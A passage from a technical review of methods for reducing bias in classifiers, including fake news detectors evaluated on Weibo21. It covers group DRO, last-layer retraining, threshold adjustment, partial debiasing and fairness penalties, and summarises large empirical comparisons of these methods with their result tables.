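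A possible reason is that a model needs to recognize the cue to treat it differently. The pattern does not always hold, since confidence regularization on SNLI lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2 and still improved accuracy on HANS. Compression correlated positively with performance on challenge data in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison included only six to eight models.

### Masking the words that act as cues

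Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, make the main model's prediction depend less on individual cue words. Their divergence-based regularization first finds the three words in each example that most affect an ordinary model's prediction. A small biased model then predicts the label from those three words alone. The more confident it is, the more likely the program is to mask the words during training. The loss is

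label loss + λ × divergence(prediction for the original text, prediction for the masked text).

Because masking is random, the model's input sometimes includes words that may be real evidence. Masking these words every time lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 83.9% and HANS accuracy from 68.6% to 67.4%.

| Method | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / Symmetric, version 2 | QQP / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5% / 62.4% | 85.6% / 63.1% | 91.0% / 33.5% |
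| Example reweighting | 81.4% / 68.6% | 87.2% / 65.6% | 85.2% / 57.4% |
| Confidence regularization | 83.9% / 67.7% | 87.9% / 66.1% | 89.0% / 43.0% |
| Divergence-based regularization | 84.5% / 68.6% | 86.4% / 66.4% | 90.7% / 41.8% |

The new method gives the best compromise on MNLI. It loses only 0.3 points on QQP and gains 8 on PAWS, while example reweighting loses 6 and gains 24. Li, Tang and colleagues took the figures for the two older methods from another paper and don't report how much results vary between runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

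Answering "different" for every PAWS pair would be about 73% accurate, better than every method in the table. This estimate comes from Utama and colleagues' experiment, where BERT's results for the two classes and its overall score of 33.5% imply that about 27% of the pairs have the same meaning. Some of the gain on PAWS may therefore come from answering "different" more often.

### Training for the worst group

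If each example has a group label, no biased model is necessary. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues define groups by combining the label with the misleading attribute, such as entailment pairs that contain a negation word. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), replaces the average loss with

loss = the largest average loss in any group.

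Suppose 95% of the examples have an average loss of 0.1 and the other 5% have an average loss of 1.0. A change to the network would raise the first loss to 0.2 and lower the second to 0.6. Ordinary training would not make this change because the overall average would rise from 0.145 to 0.22. Group DRO would make it because the largest group loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.6.

Weibo21's nine domains and two labels would give 18 groups. In each domain, accuracy is 1 − FPR on real posts and 1 − FNR on fake posts, so worst-group accuracy is 1 minus the highest FPR or FNR in any domain. M3FEND's FPR of 23.1% in Politics would put its worst-group accuracy at 76.9% or lower. Unlike Total disparity, this measure cannot improve just because the classifier gets worse on the groups where it was most accurate.

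Group DRO can fail when a network is large enough to fit every training example. All group losses then approach zero, leaving no high-loss group for the method to prioritize. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training, but average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 91.8% compared with 94.6%.

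Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C ÷ √n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. The added term would be about four times as large for the 93 fake Science posts as for the 1,471 fake Society posts.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) found that a lower group loss does not guarantee better predictions. On a task whose labels are codes and more specific sub-codes, standard group DRO reduced the average group loss but lowered F1 by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own reweighting scheme, designed to be more stable, raised both F1 scores by 1.13 points.

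### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining the whole network may be unnecessary if its features already contain the information needed to classify correctly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the backgrounds matched the type of bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on such composite images but 93.7% when the background was plain grey. It had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background.

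Deep feature reweighting trains the network normally on all the data, then discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set with groups of equal size. This second step is a logistic regression on fixed features. The table compares the method with ordinary training and group DRO. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, some of which mention identity groups.

| Dataset | Average accuracy: ordinary / group DRO / last layer | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary / group DRO / last layer |
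|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 93.5% / 94.2% | 74.9% / 91.4% / 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 92.9% / 91.3% | 46.9% / 88.9% / 88.3% |
| MNLI | 82.8% / 81.4% / 82.1% | 65.9% / 77.7% / 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 88.9% / 87.2% | 55.6% / 69.9% / 70.1% |

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer, which raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. They weight the average by each group's share of the training data, so it reflects conditions in which the cue still predicts the label. Their method also had an advantage over ordinary training because it used validation data that the ordinary network was not trained on.

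Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, removed last-layer retraining's data advantage by giving ordinary training the same extra data. They also varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1 in both stages. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balance rather than the two-stage procedure.

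Hill and colleagues found little change in average accuracy, unlike Kirichenko and colleagues. This may be partly because Hill and colleagues had already balanced the classes for both methods in the experiment with controlled ratios, so retraining had less to change.

The procedure could suit Weibo21, where making all 18 groups equal before training would discard most of the posts. Reserving a fifth of the data for the second stage would provide about 19 fake Science posts, and so about 342 posts in 18 equal groups. The feature extractor could still learn from the other four fifths. But the new last layer would learn from domains that are each half fake, so it should lose some accuracy on a test set with the original label rates.

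Exact balance may not be necessary either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy for 117,649 training mixes in a mathematical model with four groups. The balanced mix gave a mean accuracy across groups of 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least about 91.8%. Pan and colleagues also derive which change to a given mix improves this mean fastest, and that change often does not lead straight towards balance. A developer could use this to decide which posts to collect next. The mean gives every group equal weight, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost on imbalanced test data.

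Retraining the last layer cannot add evidence that the features lack, and it may not remove the cue completely. In tests on medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to misleading cues, as they report in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*

### Reweighting news for domains not seen in training

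Fake News Detection by Causal Debiasing (FNDCD) reweights training items, aiming to detect fake news in a domain absent from the training data. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025) assume in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* that some training items reflect patterns peculiar to their domain or event. FNDCD estimates the probability that each item is free of such patterns and uses it as the item's weight.

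The estimate uses the item's text and the network of comments and reposts around it. One part of the model predicts whether the item is fake, and another predicts which posts are linked. By Bayes' rule,

weight = π × L × S ÷ (π × L × S + (1 − π) × R).

Here π is the assumed share of unbiased items, L is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and S is the probability it gives to the observed links. R is the corresponding score for a biased item. If π is 0.7 and R is 0.25, an item with L × S = 0.72 receives a weight of 0.87, while one with L × S = 0.10 receives 0.48. Gong and colleagues base R on a standard normal distribution but do not explain how they turn it into a probability.

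FNDCD gives less weight to items that are hard to predict, whereas example reweighting and residual fitting give less weight to items that a biased model finds easy. A true disaster report, for example, may be hard to classify because most disaster posts in the training data are fake. FNDCD could then reduce the weight of an item that would help correct the domain bias.

Gong and colleagues trained detectors on general news from Twitter or Weibo and tested them on COVID-19 news from the other platform, so the language also changed.

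| Training data → test data | Accuracy: FNDCD / best other detector | F1 for fake news: FNDCD / best other | F1 for true news: FNDCD / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter → Weibo COVID-19 | 75.4% / 63.1% | 0.819 / 0.711 | 0.620 / 0.510 |
| Weibo → Twitter COVID-19 | 69.3% / 62.1% | 0.775 / 0.666 | 0.513 / 0.585 |

FNDCD was 12 and 7 points more accurate than the best alternatives on the two test sets. But about 63% of each set is fake, so those alternatives were only about as accurate as labeling every item fake. Labeling everything fake would also give an F1 for fake news of about 0.77 on the Twitter test, almost the same as FNDCD's 0.775. Unlike this rule, FNDCD recognizes some true news, although RoBERTa did so better on the Twitter test.

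Gong and colleagues tried a range of values for π and chose 0.7 for the Twitter training data and 0.6 for Weibo. They do not say which data they used to compare these values. If they used the COVID-19 items, the results are too favourable. They also report neither accuracy on the original domains nor error rates for separate domains, so their experiments do not measure how the reweighting affects accuracy on familiar news or whether it reduces domain bias there.

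## Adjusting thresholds and debiasing only in part

Reweighting, adversarial training and distillation all involve retraining a network. A developer can instead leave a trained detector unchanged and choose a separate cut-off for each domain. In the earlier example with two thresholds, this equalized the error rates exactly because the evidence was equally strong in both domains. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out what to do when the evidence is stronger in one domain than in the other.

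### Why some verdicts may have to be random

Raising a detector's cut-off lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. The pairs of rates at all possible cut-offs form a domain's ROC curve. Equalized odds requires all domains to have the same pair of rates, though the cut-offs may differ.

Suppose half the posts are fake in both Military and Science, and a detector has four possible cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Military FPR / FNR | Science FPR / FNR |
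|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% / 40% | 5% / 60% |
| 0.5 | 10% / 10% | 20% / 30% |
| 0.2 | 30% / 5% | 50% / 10% |
| 0.05 | 74% / 0% | 90% / 2% |

The most accurate cut-off is 0.5 in both domains, with an error of 10% in Military and 25% in Science. No pair of rates appears in both columns, so fixed cut-offs can achieve equalized odds only by flagging everything or nothing.

A partly random rule can do better. In Military, the detector flags every post above 0.9, no post below 0.05, and a random quarter of the posts in between. It then flags 20% of the real posts, made up of the 2% that score above 0.9 and a quarter of the 72% that score between the two cut-offs. It misses 30% of the fakes, which is three quarters of the 40% in that range. Both rates match those for Science at a threshold of 0.5. Military's error has risen from 10% to 25%, while Science's is unchanged.

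At any given FPR, the other domains can do no better than the domain with the highest FNR. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive, because whoever runs the classifier is worse off when it performs poorly for one group and can improve it by collecting better data. On a news platform, however, the people who read and write military news would bear much of the harm. Random verdicts are also hard to justify to someone whose true report the platform flagged when it left up another report with the same score.

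A developer can avoid randomness by equalizing only one of the two rates. In the example, cut-offs of 0.5 in Military and 0.2 in Science make both FNRs 10%, but leave the FPRs at 10% and 50%. A developer can also tolerate a small gap between domains. If each rate may differ by five points, Military can have an FPR of 15% and an FNR of 25%, which lowers its error from 25% to 20%. This compromise still needs some randomness, but others may not.

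Hardt and colleagues compared a lender's profit under different fairness rules, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for people in four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender profits from a loan if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the profit earned by using the most profitable cut-off for each group. Approving the same share of reliable borrowers in every group kept 92.8%, equalized odds kept 80.2% and demographic parity kept 69.8%.

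### Comparison with debiasing during training

In theory, such a simple method can be the best one available. If a detector's score is the true probability that a post is fake, given its text and domain, the text gives no further information about the label. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best classifier that meets equalized odds then needs only the score and the domain, and that a score close to the true probability gives a nearly optimal result. How close real scores come has to be measured in experiments.

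Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Five datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, and the sixth covered the use of medical services. For each dataset, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Four of the methods were ordinary learning methods, and the rest combined one of these with a fairness method that changes the data or the training.

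Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage. Researchers had applied it to weaker models than its competitors used, and had required it to make error rates exactly equal across groups while the competitors left a gap. To correct the first problem, they took every model, including the debiased ones, and chose the group cut-offs that made it most accurate, ignoring fairness. They call this unprocessing. They then picked the most accurate model and adjusted its cut-offs again for a series of permitted gaps in error rates.

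With different cut-offs, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The extra computation usually took seconds, whereas one of the best training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training. In one plotted example, allowing a gap of 0.05 removed the need for random decisions.

Debiasing during training still had some value, since the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method in three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may produce better scores because they use more computation.

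The results may not carry over to fake news detection. Cruz and Hardt did not test on text or images, and their scores were probably close to ideal because gradient-boosted trees work well on large tables. The confidence intervals were wide on the medical data, which had about 49,000 rows. Cruz and Hardt also cite cases, constructed by other researchers in 2017, where threshold adjustment is not optimal.

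Later studies of tabular data mostly agree, although none of those below repeats the experiment. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 pairs of cut-offs and found a clearly better frontier than one training method had produced. It chose the best pairs on the test data, which gives thresholds a slight advantage. The training method had in effect learned different thresholds for the groups without access to the group label. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used artificial data generated with privacy protection and found that adjusting outputs reduced bias most for a given level of performance, although one of its three output methods was unreliable. Combining the two approaches does not seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the combination usually performed between the two methods on their own.

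### What threshold adjustment needs

A platform must know a post's domain before it can choose the cut-off. In the earlier example, once the error rates are equal, the detector flags a Finance post that has a 50% chance of being fake but not a Disaster post with the same chance.

*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes the need for a group label at prediction time as a serious practical limitation. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) includes a version that works without the label, but using the label usually gives fairer results. A platform could predict the domain from the text, but many posts fit several domains. The platform would also have to refit the cut-offs to flag more or fewer posts overall, because the framework's adjusted scores are fair only at the threshold chosen for them.

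The method also needs enough labelled posts in every domain to measure the error rates. To estimate an FPR of 10% to within two points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 860 real posts. Weibo21 has only 185 real posts in its Disaster domain. A held-out fifth of the dataset would contain about 37 of them, enough to estimate an FPR of 15% only to within about 12 points. By comparison, Cruz and Hardt set their census thresholds on about 120,000 rows or more.

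### Debiased classifiers on new data

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested whether fairness on the training data carries over to new data. They ran nine experiments on data about income, credit, crime, health and similar subjects. In each, they trained random forests on 100 splits of the data and compared them with versions debiased in three ways. One method reweighted the training examples, another adjusted the outputs for equalized odds, and the third adjusted them for a chosen combination of accuracy and fairness.

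In four of the nine experiments, no method reached full fairness on the test data. Many debiased classifiers were less fair than the originals, and accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. Results varied widely between splits in nearly all the experiments, so a developer who tried only one split could have concluded that a method worked when it did nothing, or the reverse.

Part of the failure arose because the first two methods often targeted a different kind of fairness from the one Agrawal and colleagues measured, which is a simpler cause than poor generalization. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure demographic parity, which the reweighting targets, in any experiment, and they measured an error rate that equalized odds covers in only three. In the others, they mostly measured whether positive or negative predictions were equally reliable in each group. They recognize this mismatch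 in a later experiment, where the equalized odds method made predictions less equally reliable. The mismatch cannot explain the wide variation between splits, because the target and the measure stayed the same throughout each experiment.

### How rare groups add variance

Their theorem traces the variation to the size of the groups. Suppose a developer judges a classifier by

(1 − w) × error + w × unfairness,

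where w is the weight on fairness. On a sample of m items, the unfairness term contributes a variance of about

w² × Σ k_s² × σ_s² ÷ (m × π_s).

The sum runs over the groups s, where π_s is a group's share of the data, σ_s² is the variance of the relevant outcome within the group, and k_s measures how much the unfairness score changes with the group's rate. Since m × π_s is the number of items in the group, smaller groups contribute more variance because their rates are less reliable. All else being equal, Science contributes about eleven times as much variance as Society in Weibo21. The full formula also contains terms for differences in error and for the covariance between error and unfairness.

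The theorem describes only how far a fixed classifier's measured score differs from its true value. Training on noisy measurements could make the classifier itself vary too. In a simulation with 20,000 artificial items, the fairness of trained classifiers did vary more when one group was rarer. Agrawal and colleagues expected the standard deviation to grow in inverse proportion to the group's share. But their formula implies that the variance grows this way, so the formula alone predicts that the standard deviation would only double if the group were a quarter as common.

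### Debiasing in part

Because the variance term contains w², halving the weight on fairness cuts it to a quarter. Agrawal and colleagues therefore propose partial debiasing, which applies only a fraction of the full correction. For output adjustment, they multiply the probability of changing each verdict by that fraction. For reweighting, they use

weight = (1 − fraction) × 1 + fraction × full weight.

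In Weibo21, full weights of 2.13 for real Disaster posts and 0.65 for fake ones lower the domain's effective share of fake posts from 76% to 49%. Half-strength weights of 1.57 and 0.82 lower it to 63%.

A small correction can leave less bias than a full one when the measured gap is mostly noise. Suppose the FPR in Disaster is 4 points too high, but the developer's estimate of this gap has a standard error of 6 points. Cancelling the entire estimated gap leaves a true gap that is typically 6 points, which is worse than doing nothing. The best fraction to cancel is

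gap² ÷ (gap² + standard error²),

or 31% here, which leaves a typical gap of 3.3 points. If the true gap were 15 points, the best fraction would be 86%. The developer does not know the true gap, so in practice the fraction has to come from tests on held-out data.

Partial debiasing gave fairer classifiers than full debiasing in 12 of Agrawal and colleagues' 27 combinations of experiment and method. That is a good reason to test several strengths, but not to assume that partial debiasing is better. Comparing several partial strengths with one full strength also gives partial debiasing more chances to appear fairer by luck.

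The effect of debiasing strength also depends on the method. On census income data, gradually increasing the strength changed almost nothing with reweighting and worsened both accuracy and the measured fairness with the equalized odds method. Only the third method, which targeted the kind of fairness being measured, improved it, and accuracy fell as fairness rose.

### How a penalty weight traces a curve

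Developers can also control the strength of debiasing during training, by adding a penalty for differences between groups. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use the loss

label loss + α × divergence + (β ÷ 2) × sum of squared network weights.

The divergence compares the distributions p and q of the predictions in two groups:

divergence = −log[(Σ p × q)² ÷ (Σ p² × Σ q²)].

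It is zero when the distributions are the same. For continuous predictions, integrals replace the sums. The last term of the loss keeps the network's weights small and does not depend on the groups.

Suppose a detector labels 75% of Disaster posts and 30% of Finance posts as fake. Treating these labels as the predictions gives a divergence of 0.82. If the shares move to 60% and 40%, the divergence falls to 0.16. With α = 0.05, this change lowers the total loss only if the label loss rises by less than 0.033. With α = 0.5, the limit is 0.33. A developer can therefore train the network once for each of several values of α and plot the resulting compromises as a curve of accuracy against disparity.

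This penalty pushes towards demographic parity, so it can preserve less accuracy when label rates differ between groups. Liu and colleagues tested it on the Adult census income dataset, with gender as the group. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten splits for the new penalty and four older ones.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.63% ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 |
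| Difference in average prediction | 82.42% ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 81.90% ± 0.68 | 2.47 ± 0.52 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt criterion | 82.89% ± 0.23 | 2.66 ± 0.54 |
| Mutual information | 81.81% ± 0.52 | 0.71 ± 0.40 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.31% ± 0.47 | 2.42 ± 0.85 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty removed about 85% of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The mutual information penalty removed more of the gap but also lowered accuracy more, so the table alone cannot show which is better. The two may be at different points on similar trade-off curves. A fair comparison requires measuring the gaps at the same accuracy, and Liu and colleagues report that their method usually had the smallest gap when compared this way.

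Past a certain accuracy, the gap can rise sharply, so that a small further gain in accuracy widens it a lot. On Adult, this rise began at about 82% accuracy with many of the older penalties and at about 85% with the new one.

Strengthening the penalty by raising α does not always make a model fairer. On the same data, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it further to 0.1 made fairness much worse. Developers therefore have to measure each model.

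### Reading a curve with sampling error

Every point on such a curve is an estimate. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, evaluated one model on two samples of reoffending data and got two different curves. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, the model looked clearly fairer on one curve than on the other.

They propose drawing a confidence band instead of a line. To avoid training dozens of models, they train one network that takes the penalty weight as an extra input and can produce the whole curve. For each weight, they use held-out data to calculate a lower limit for accuracy and an upper limit for the gap, which give the upper edge of the band. The lower edge is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how far the network is from the best possible one. They train two ordinary models for comparison and move the edge down if those achieve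 a better trade-off.

If a method's result lies above the band, a better compromise probably exists. Results within the band could differ by chance alone, and results below it should be rare. In tests on tabular, image and text data, 45% of adversarial training results lay above the band, compared with 3% for the best published penalty.

The figure was 35% for a method that adjusts outputs, which seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. However, that method started from one trained classifier, while Cruz and Hardt selected the most accurate of many. The tests also included images and text, where scores may be further from ideal.

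A simple formula for the width of such intervals shows the difficulty with Weibo21. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality places the true accuracy within

√(log 40 ÷ 2n)

of the accuracy measured on n posts. On a fifth of the dataset, this is 3.2 percentage points for the overall accuracy and about 20 points for Science. The inequality is cautious, and other methods give narrower intervals, but many published differences between detectors are smaller than either figure.

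Picking the best of many noisy results makes a frontier look better than it is, as happened in the grid search over sampling ratios. Cruz and Hardt avoid this by choosing models and thresholds on validation data and reporting results on separate test data.

Confidence intervals computed by resampling the test set can also be misleading when the vertical axis is a disparity. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of about 50 items each and resampled the items to estimate the variance between groups. When the groups truly performed equally well, the usual 95% intervals never contained the correct value of zero. Resampling adds to the noise already in the data, and both sources of noise raise the measured disparity. After correcting for both, the intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of the simulations. If a curve of Total disparity levels off near the noise level calculated earlier,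 there may be no real bias left for a stronger penalty to remove.

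## What large comparisons of debiasing methods found

Researchers who test their own debiasing method also choose the competing methods, datasets and settings, so independent comparisons of many methods on the same tasks can give different results. For example, *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) criticized five earlier methods for lowering accuracy and F1. It proposed Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial records until every combination of group and label is equally common. But *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that Fair-SMOTE was among the three methods that most often lowered predictive performance.

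### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

An earlier comparison, *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* (2020), applied seven methods to 40 models. Chen and colleagues tested twelve methods, which they count as 17 because three have several settings. Their five datasets are tables about people, covering income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and medical care. Some datasets have two group attributes, such as sex and race, so there are eight tasks in total. They trained seven models for each task and ran each of the 938 combinations of method, task and model on 50 random splits.

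Debiasing significantly lowered accuracy in 66% of the combinations. Across all eleven performance measures, which include precision and recall for each class, the share of combinations with a significant drop ranged from 42% to 66% and averaged 53%. Debiasing improved fairness in 46% of the combinations on average, and this share varied with the fairness measure used.

| Gap between groups | Combinations in which debiasing significantly narrowed it |
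|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions (demographic parity) | 59% |
| True positive rate | 52% |
| Average of the gaps in true and false positive rates | 50% |
| Total error rate | 24% |

The low figure for total error rates fits the earlier example in which demographic parity raised the error rate far more in Disaster than in Finance.

Chen and colleagues found that fairness and performance both worsened in 25% of cases. One reason is that a method tuned for one kind of fairness can harm another. For example, reject option classification changes uncertain predictions to favour the disadvantaged group. When it was tuned for demographic parity, accuracy and parity both worsened in only 1.3% of runs, but in 22.6% accuracy fell and the average gap between groups in true and false positive rates widened.

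Results also varied widely by method. Reweighting lowered performance least often, in 27% of scenarios. A method that learns features that obscure group information improved fairness most often, in 71% of scenarios, but caused large falls in performance in 89%. Parikh and colleagues found a similar result with marginal alignment.

"Large" here describes the size of a change relative to the variation between runs, not its practical importance. The income dataset has about 13,600 test records, so accuracy should vary by roughly 0.3 percentage points between splits, and a fall of a quarter of a point could count as large. The percentages measure how often debiasing measurably worsens a classifier's performance, not how many more people receive a wrong decision.

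### The Fairea baseline

A developer can always narrow a gap by making a classifier worse for everyone. Hort and colleagues proposed a test called Fairea in 2021 to check whether a debiasing method does better than that. It takes the ordinary classifier's predictions, picks a random share m of them and replaces these with the most common label. On average,

accuracy = (1 − m) × original accuracy + m × share of the most common label

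gap = (1 − m) × original gap.

The second formula holds for gaps in positive predictions and in true or false positive rates. Raising m from 10% to 100% produces a line of classifiers that become fairer but less useful. A method beats this baseline if it improves both fairness and performance, or if it loses less performance than the baseline for the same gain in fairness.

Replacing predictions with a single label does not work for gaps in total error rates, and may widen them. If a classifier gives everyone the same label, its error rates still differ between groups by as much as their label rates do.

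In the 2022 comparison, reweighting beat the baseline in 77% of cases, the highest share of any method. An output adjustment designed to keep scores calibrated had the lowest share, at 13%.

Xiao, Xue and colleagues used the same test in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (December 2025). Their method, Correlation Tuning, changes the recorded group of some training examples until group and label are no longer correlated. Suppose 62 of 200 men and 11 of 100 women in the data have a high income. Recording 18 of the high-earning men as women makes the share of high earners about 24% in both groups. The labels and all other features stay the same.

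One comparison covered ten tasks and six kinds of model, using 15 pairs of fairness and performance measures. A version of the new method that searches for the best number of changes beat the baseline in 79.9% of cases, and a version that calculates the number directly did so in 79.2%. Of the existing methods tested, MirrorFair did best, at 76.7%, and the best one that changes only the training data reached 61.9%.

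In one of these tasks, logistic regression predicted income with 82% accuracy and a gap of 0.17 between the rates of positive predictions for men and women. The searching version reduced the gap to 0.06 and accuracy to 81%. The most common label covers 76.1% of these records, so replacing enough predictions with that label to narrow the gap by the same amount would lower accuracy by almost four points.

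Xiao and colleagues did not include reweighting, a much older method that had reached 77% on a different set of tasks. Their results therefore do not show whether Correlation Tuning improves on reweighting.

When performance is measured by accuracy, the test is harder to pass the more common the majority label is. In the bank marketing data, that label covers 87.3% of records. If a classifier there is 90% accurate, replacing all its predictions with the majority label removes the gap and lowers accuracy by less than three points, so a debiasing method has little room to do better. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues report worse trade-offs on imbalanced datasets.

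On Weibo21, the baseline of relabelling random posts as real would be very easy to beat. EANN's adversary reduced Total disparity by 19% and F1 by about one point. Random relabelling would lower accuracy by nearly eight points for the same reduction in disparity. A fake news detector could therefore beat this baseline and still be far from the Pareto frontier.

### The same datasets and two groups at a time

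Most large comparisons reuse a few datasets, so agreement between two studies may reflect peculiarities of the data they share. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets. Their study and that of Xiao and colleagues both use the income data, which come from the 1994 US census, as well as the reoffending and medical care data.

Most of the tasks also compare only two groups, while a method for Weibo21 must reduce bias across nine domains at once, some of them small. Label rates differ by up to 49 percentage points between Weibo21 domains, compared with 20 points between men and women in the income data. Demographic parity should therefore reduce accuracy more on Weibo21, but it is hard to tell from the comparisons how well other methods would work on small domains.

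### Levelling down or transfer

Average performance does not show which group does worse when debiasing narrows the gap between groups. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier studies that found levelling down, where the gap narrows because performance falls. Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that debiasing image classifiers lowered performance for every group, and most for the group that had started with the best performance. Maheshwari and colleagues (2023) studied image and language data with several group attributes, and found that debiasing harmed the best-served group without helping the worst-served one.

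Chen, Li and colleagues tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data. In these tasks, a positive prediction is a benefit, such as being judged creditworthy, and the privileged group is the one that usually receives it more often. In the 32 tasks with a single group attribute, the share of positive predictions for the privileged group fell significantly in 52% of method-task combinations and rose in 7%. For the unprivileged group, it rose in 64% and fell in 3%.

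The table gives average changes in percentage points for four of the methods. Without debiasing, the average share of positive predictions was 48.9% in the privileged group and 34.8% in the other, and the true positive rates were 70.4% and 60.5%.

| Method | Positive predictions: privileged / unprivileged | True positive rate: privileged / unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −2.6 / +0.6 | −4.9 / +4.3 |
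| Reweighting | −4.3 / +3.6 | −5.8 / +5.5 |
| Output adjustment for equalized odds | −2.4 / +4.4 | −4.3 / +2.5 |
| Fair-SMOTE | −2.6 / +4.9 | −3.5 / +8.1 |

Depending on the method, the true positive rate rose for the unprivileged group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell for the privileged group in 25% to 63%, counting only changes with a large effect size. Larger improvements in fairness came with larger changes for both groups. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, although the reported gains and losses are not exactly equal.

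False positive rates usually moved in the same direction as true positive rates, down for the privileged group and up for the unprivileged group. Setting a stricter decision threshold for the privileged group and a more lenient one for the unprivileged group would have the same effect. Much of what these methods do may therefore resemble threshold adjustment.

Model capacity may explain why the tabular results differ from those of image and language studies. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that large image models fit the training data almost perfectly, so a fairness constraint holds in training but fails on new images. In the tabular tasks, the average training error was 9%, and the groups' rates changed in the same way on training and test data. Chen, Li and colleagues did not vary model capacity, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, fake news detectors built on large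 text and image networks are more at risk of levelling down than the tabular results suggest.

The choice of measure may also affect whether a study records a gain or a loss for a group, because the group can receive more benefits while its predictions become less accurate. Suppose 11% of a group have a high income, and debiasing raises their true positive rate from 20% to 40% and their false positive rate from 2% to 10%. The classifier then identifies twice as many of the group's high earners, but its accuracy for the group falls from 89.4% to 84.5%.

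### Applying a method to one group only

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried to help the unprivileged group without harming the privileged one. They adapted MirrorFair, which trains a second model on a copy of the data with everyone's group reversed and combines the two models' predictions. Their version uses the combined predictions only for the unprivileged group and keeps the original model's predictions for everyone else.

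The privileged group's share of positive predictions was significantly higher than with the full method in 19 of 32 tasks and lower in one. The unprivileged group's results hardly changed. Accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks, better in two and worse in two. Precision was worse in six tasks and never better.

The gaps between the groups were often wider than with the full method. Demographic parity was worse in 16 tasks, because the privileged group no longer lost anything, and better in one. The overall share of positive predictions rose by 3.3 percentage points over ordinary training, compared with 2.3 for the full method. A lender with a fixed budget could grant these extra loans only by refusing other applicants.

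The approach also treats people differently because of their group. Two applicants with the same prediction from the ordinary model could receive different decisions, because only one is eligible for the correction. People refused under the ordinary model may reasonably object, and in lending or hiring the practice may be unlawful. A supporter could reply that the ordinary predictions already favour the privileged group, so leaving them unchanged is not neutral.

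This objection is weaker for news, because finance and disaster reporting are not protected groups. But it is less clear which domain to help, because disaster reporting has more false alarms and finance reporting has more missed fakes.

### Harm that the averages conceal

A debiasing method can narrow the gap between men and women while making results worse for women of one race. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) measured how often this happens. Tomar used newer US census data to predict income, employment, public health coverage and whether people had moved, with 28 ways of splitting the data for each task and five random seeds. In some runs, the debiasing methods had only some or none of the race and sex labels, but Tomar always used the full labels to evaluate the results.

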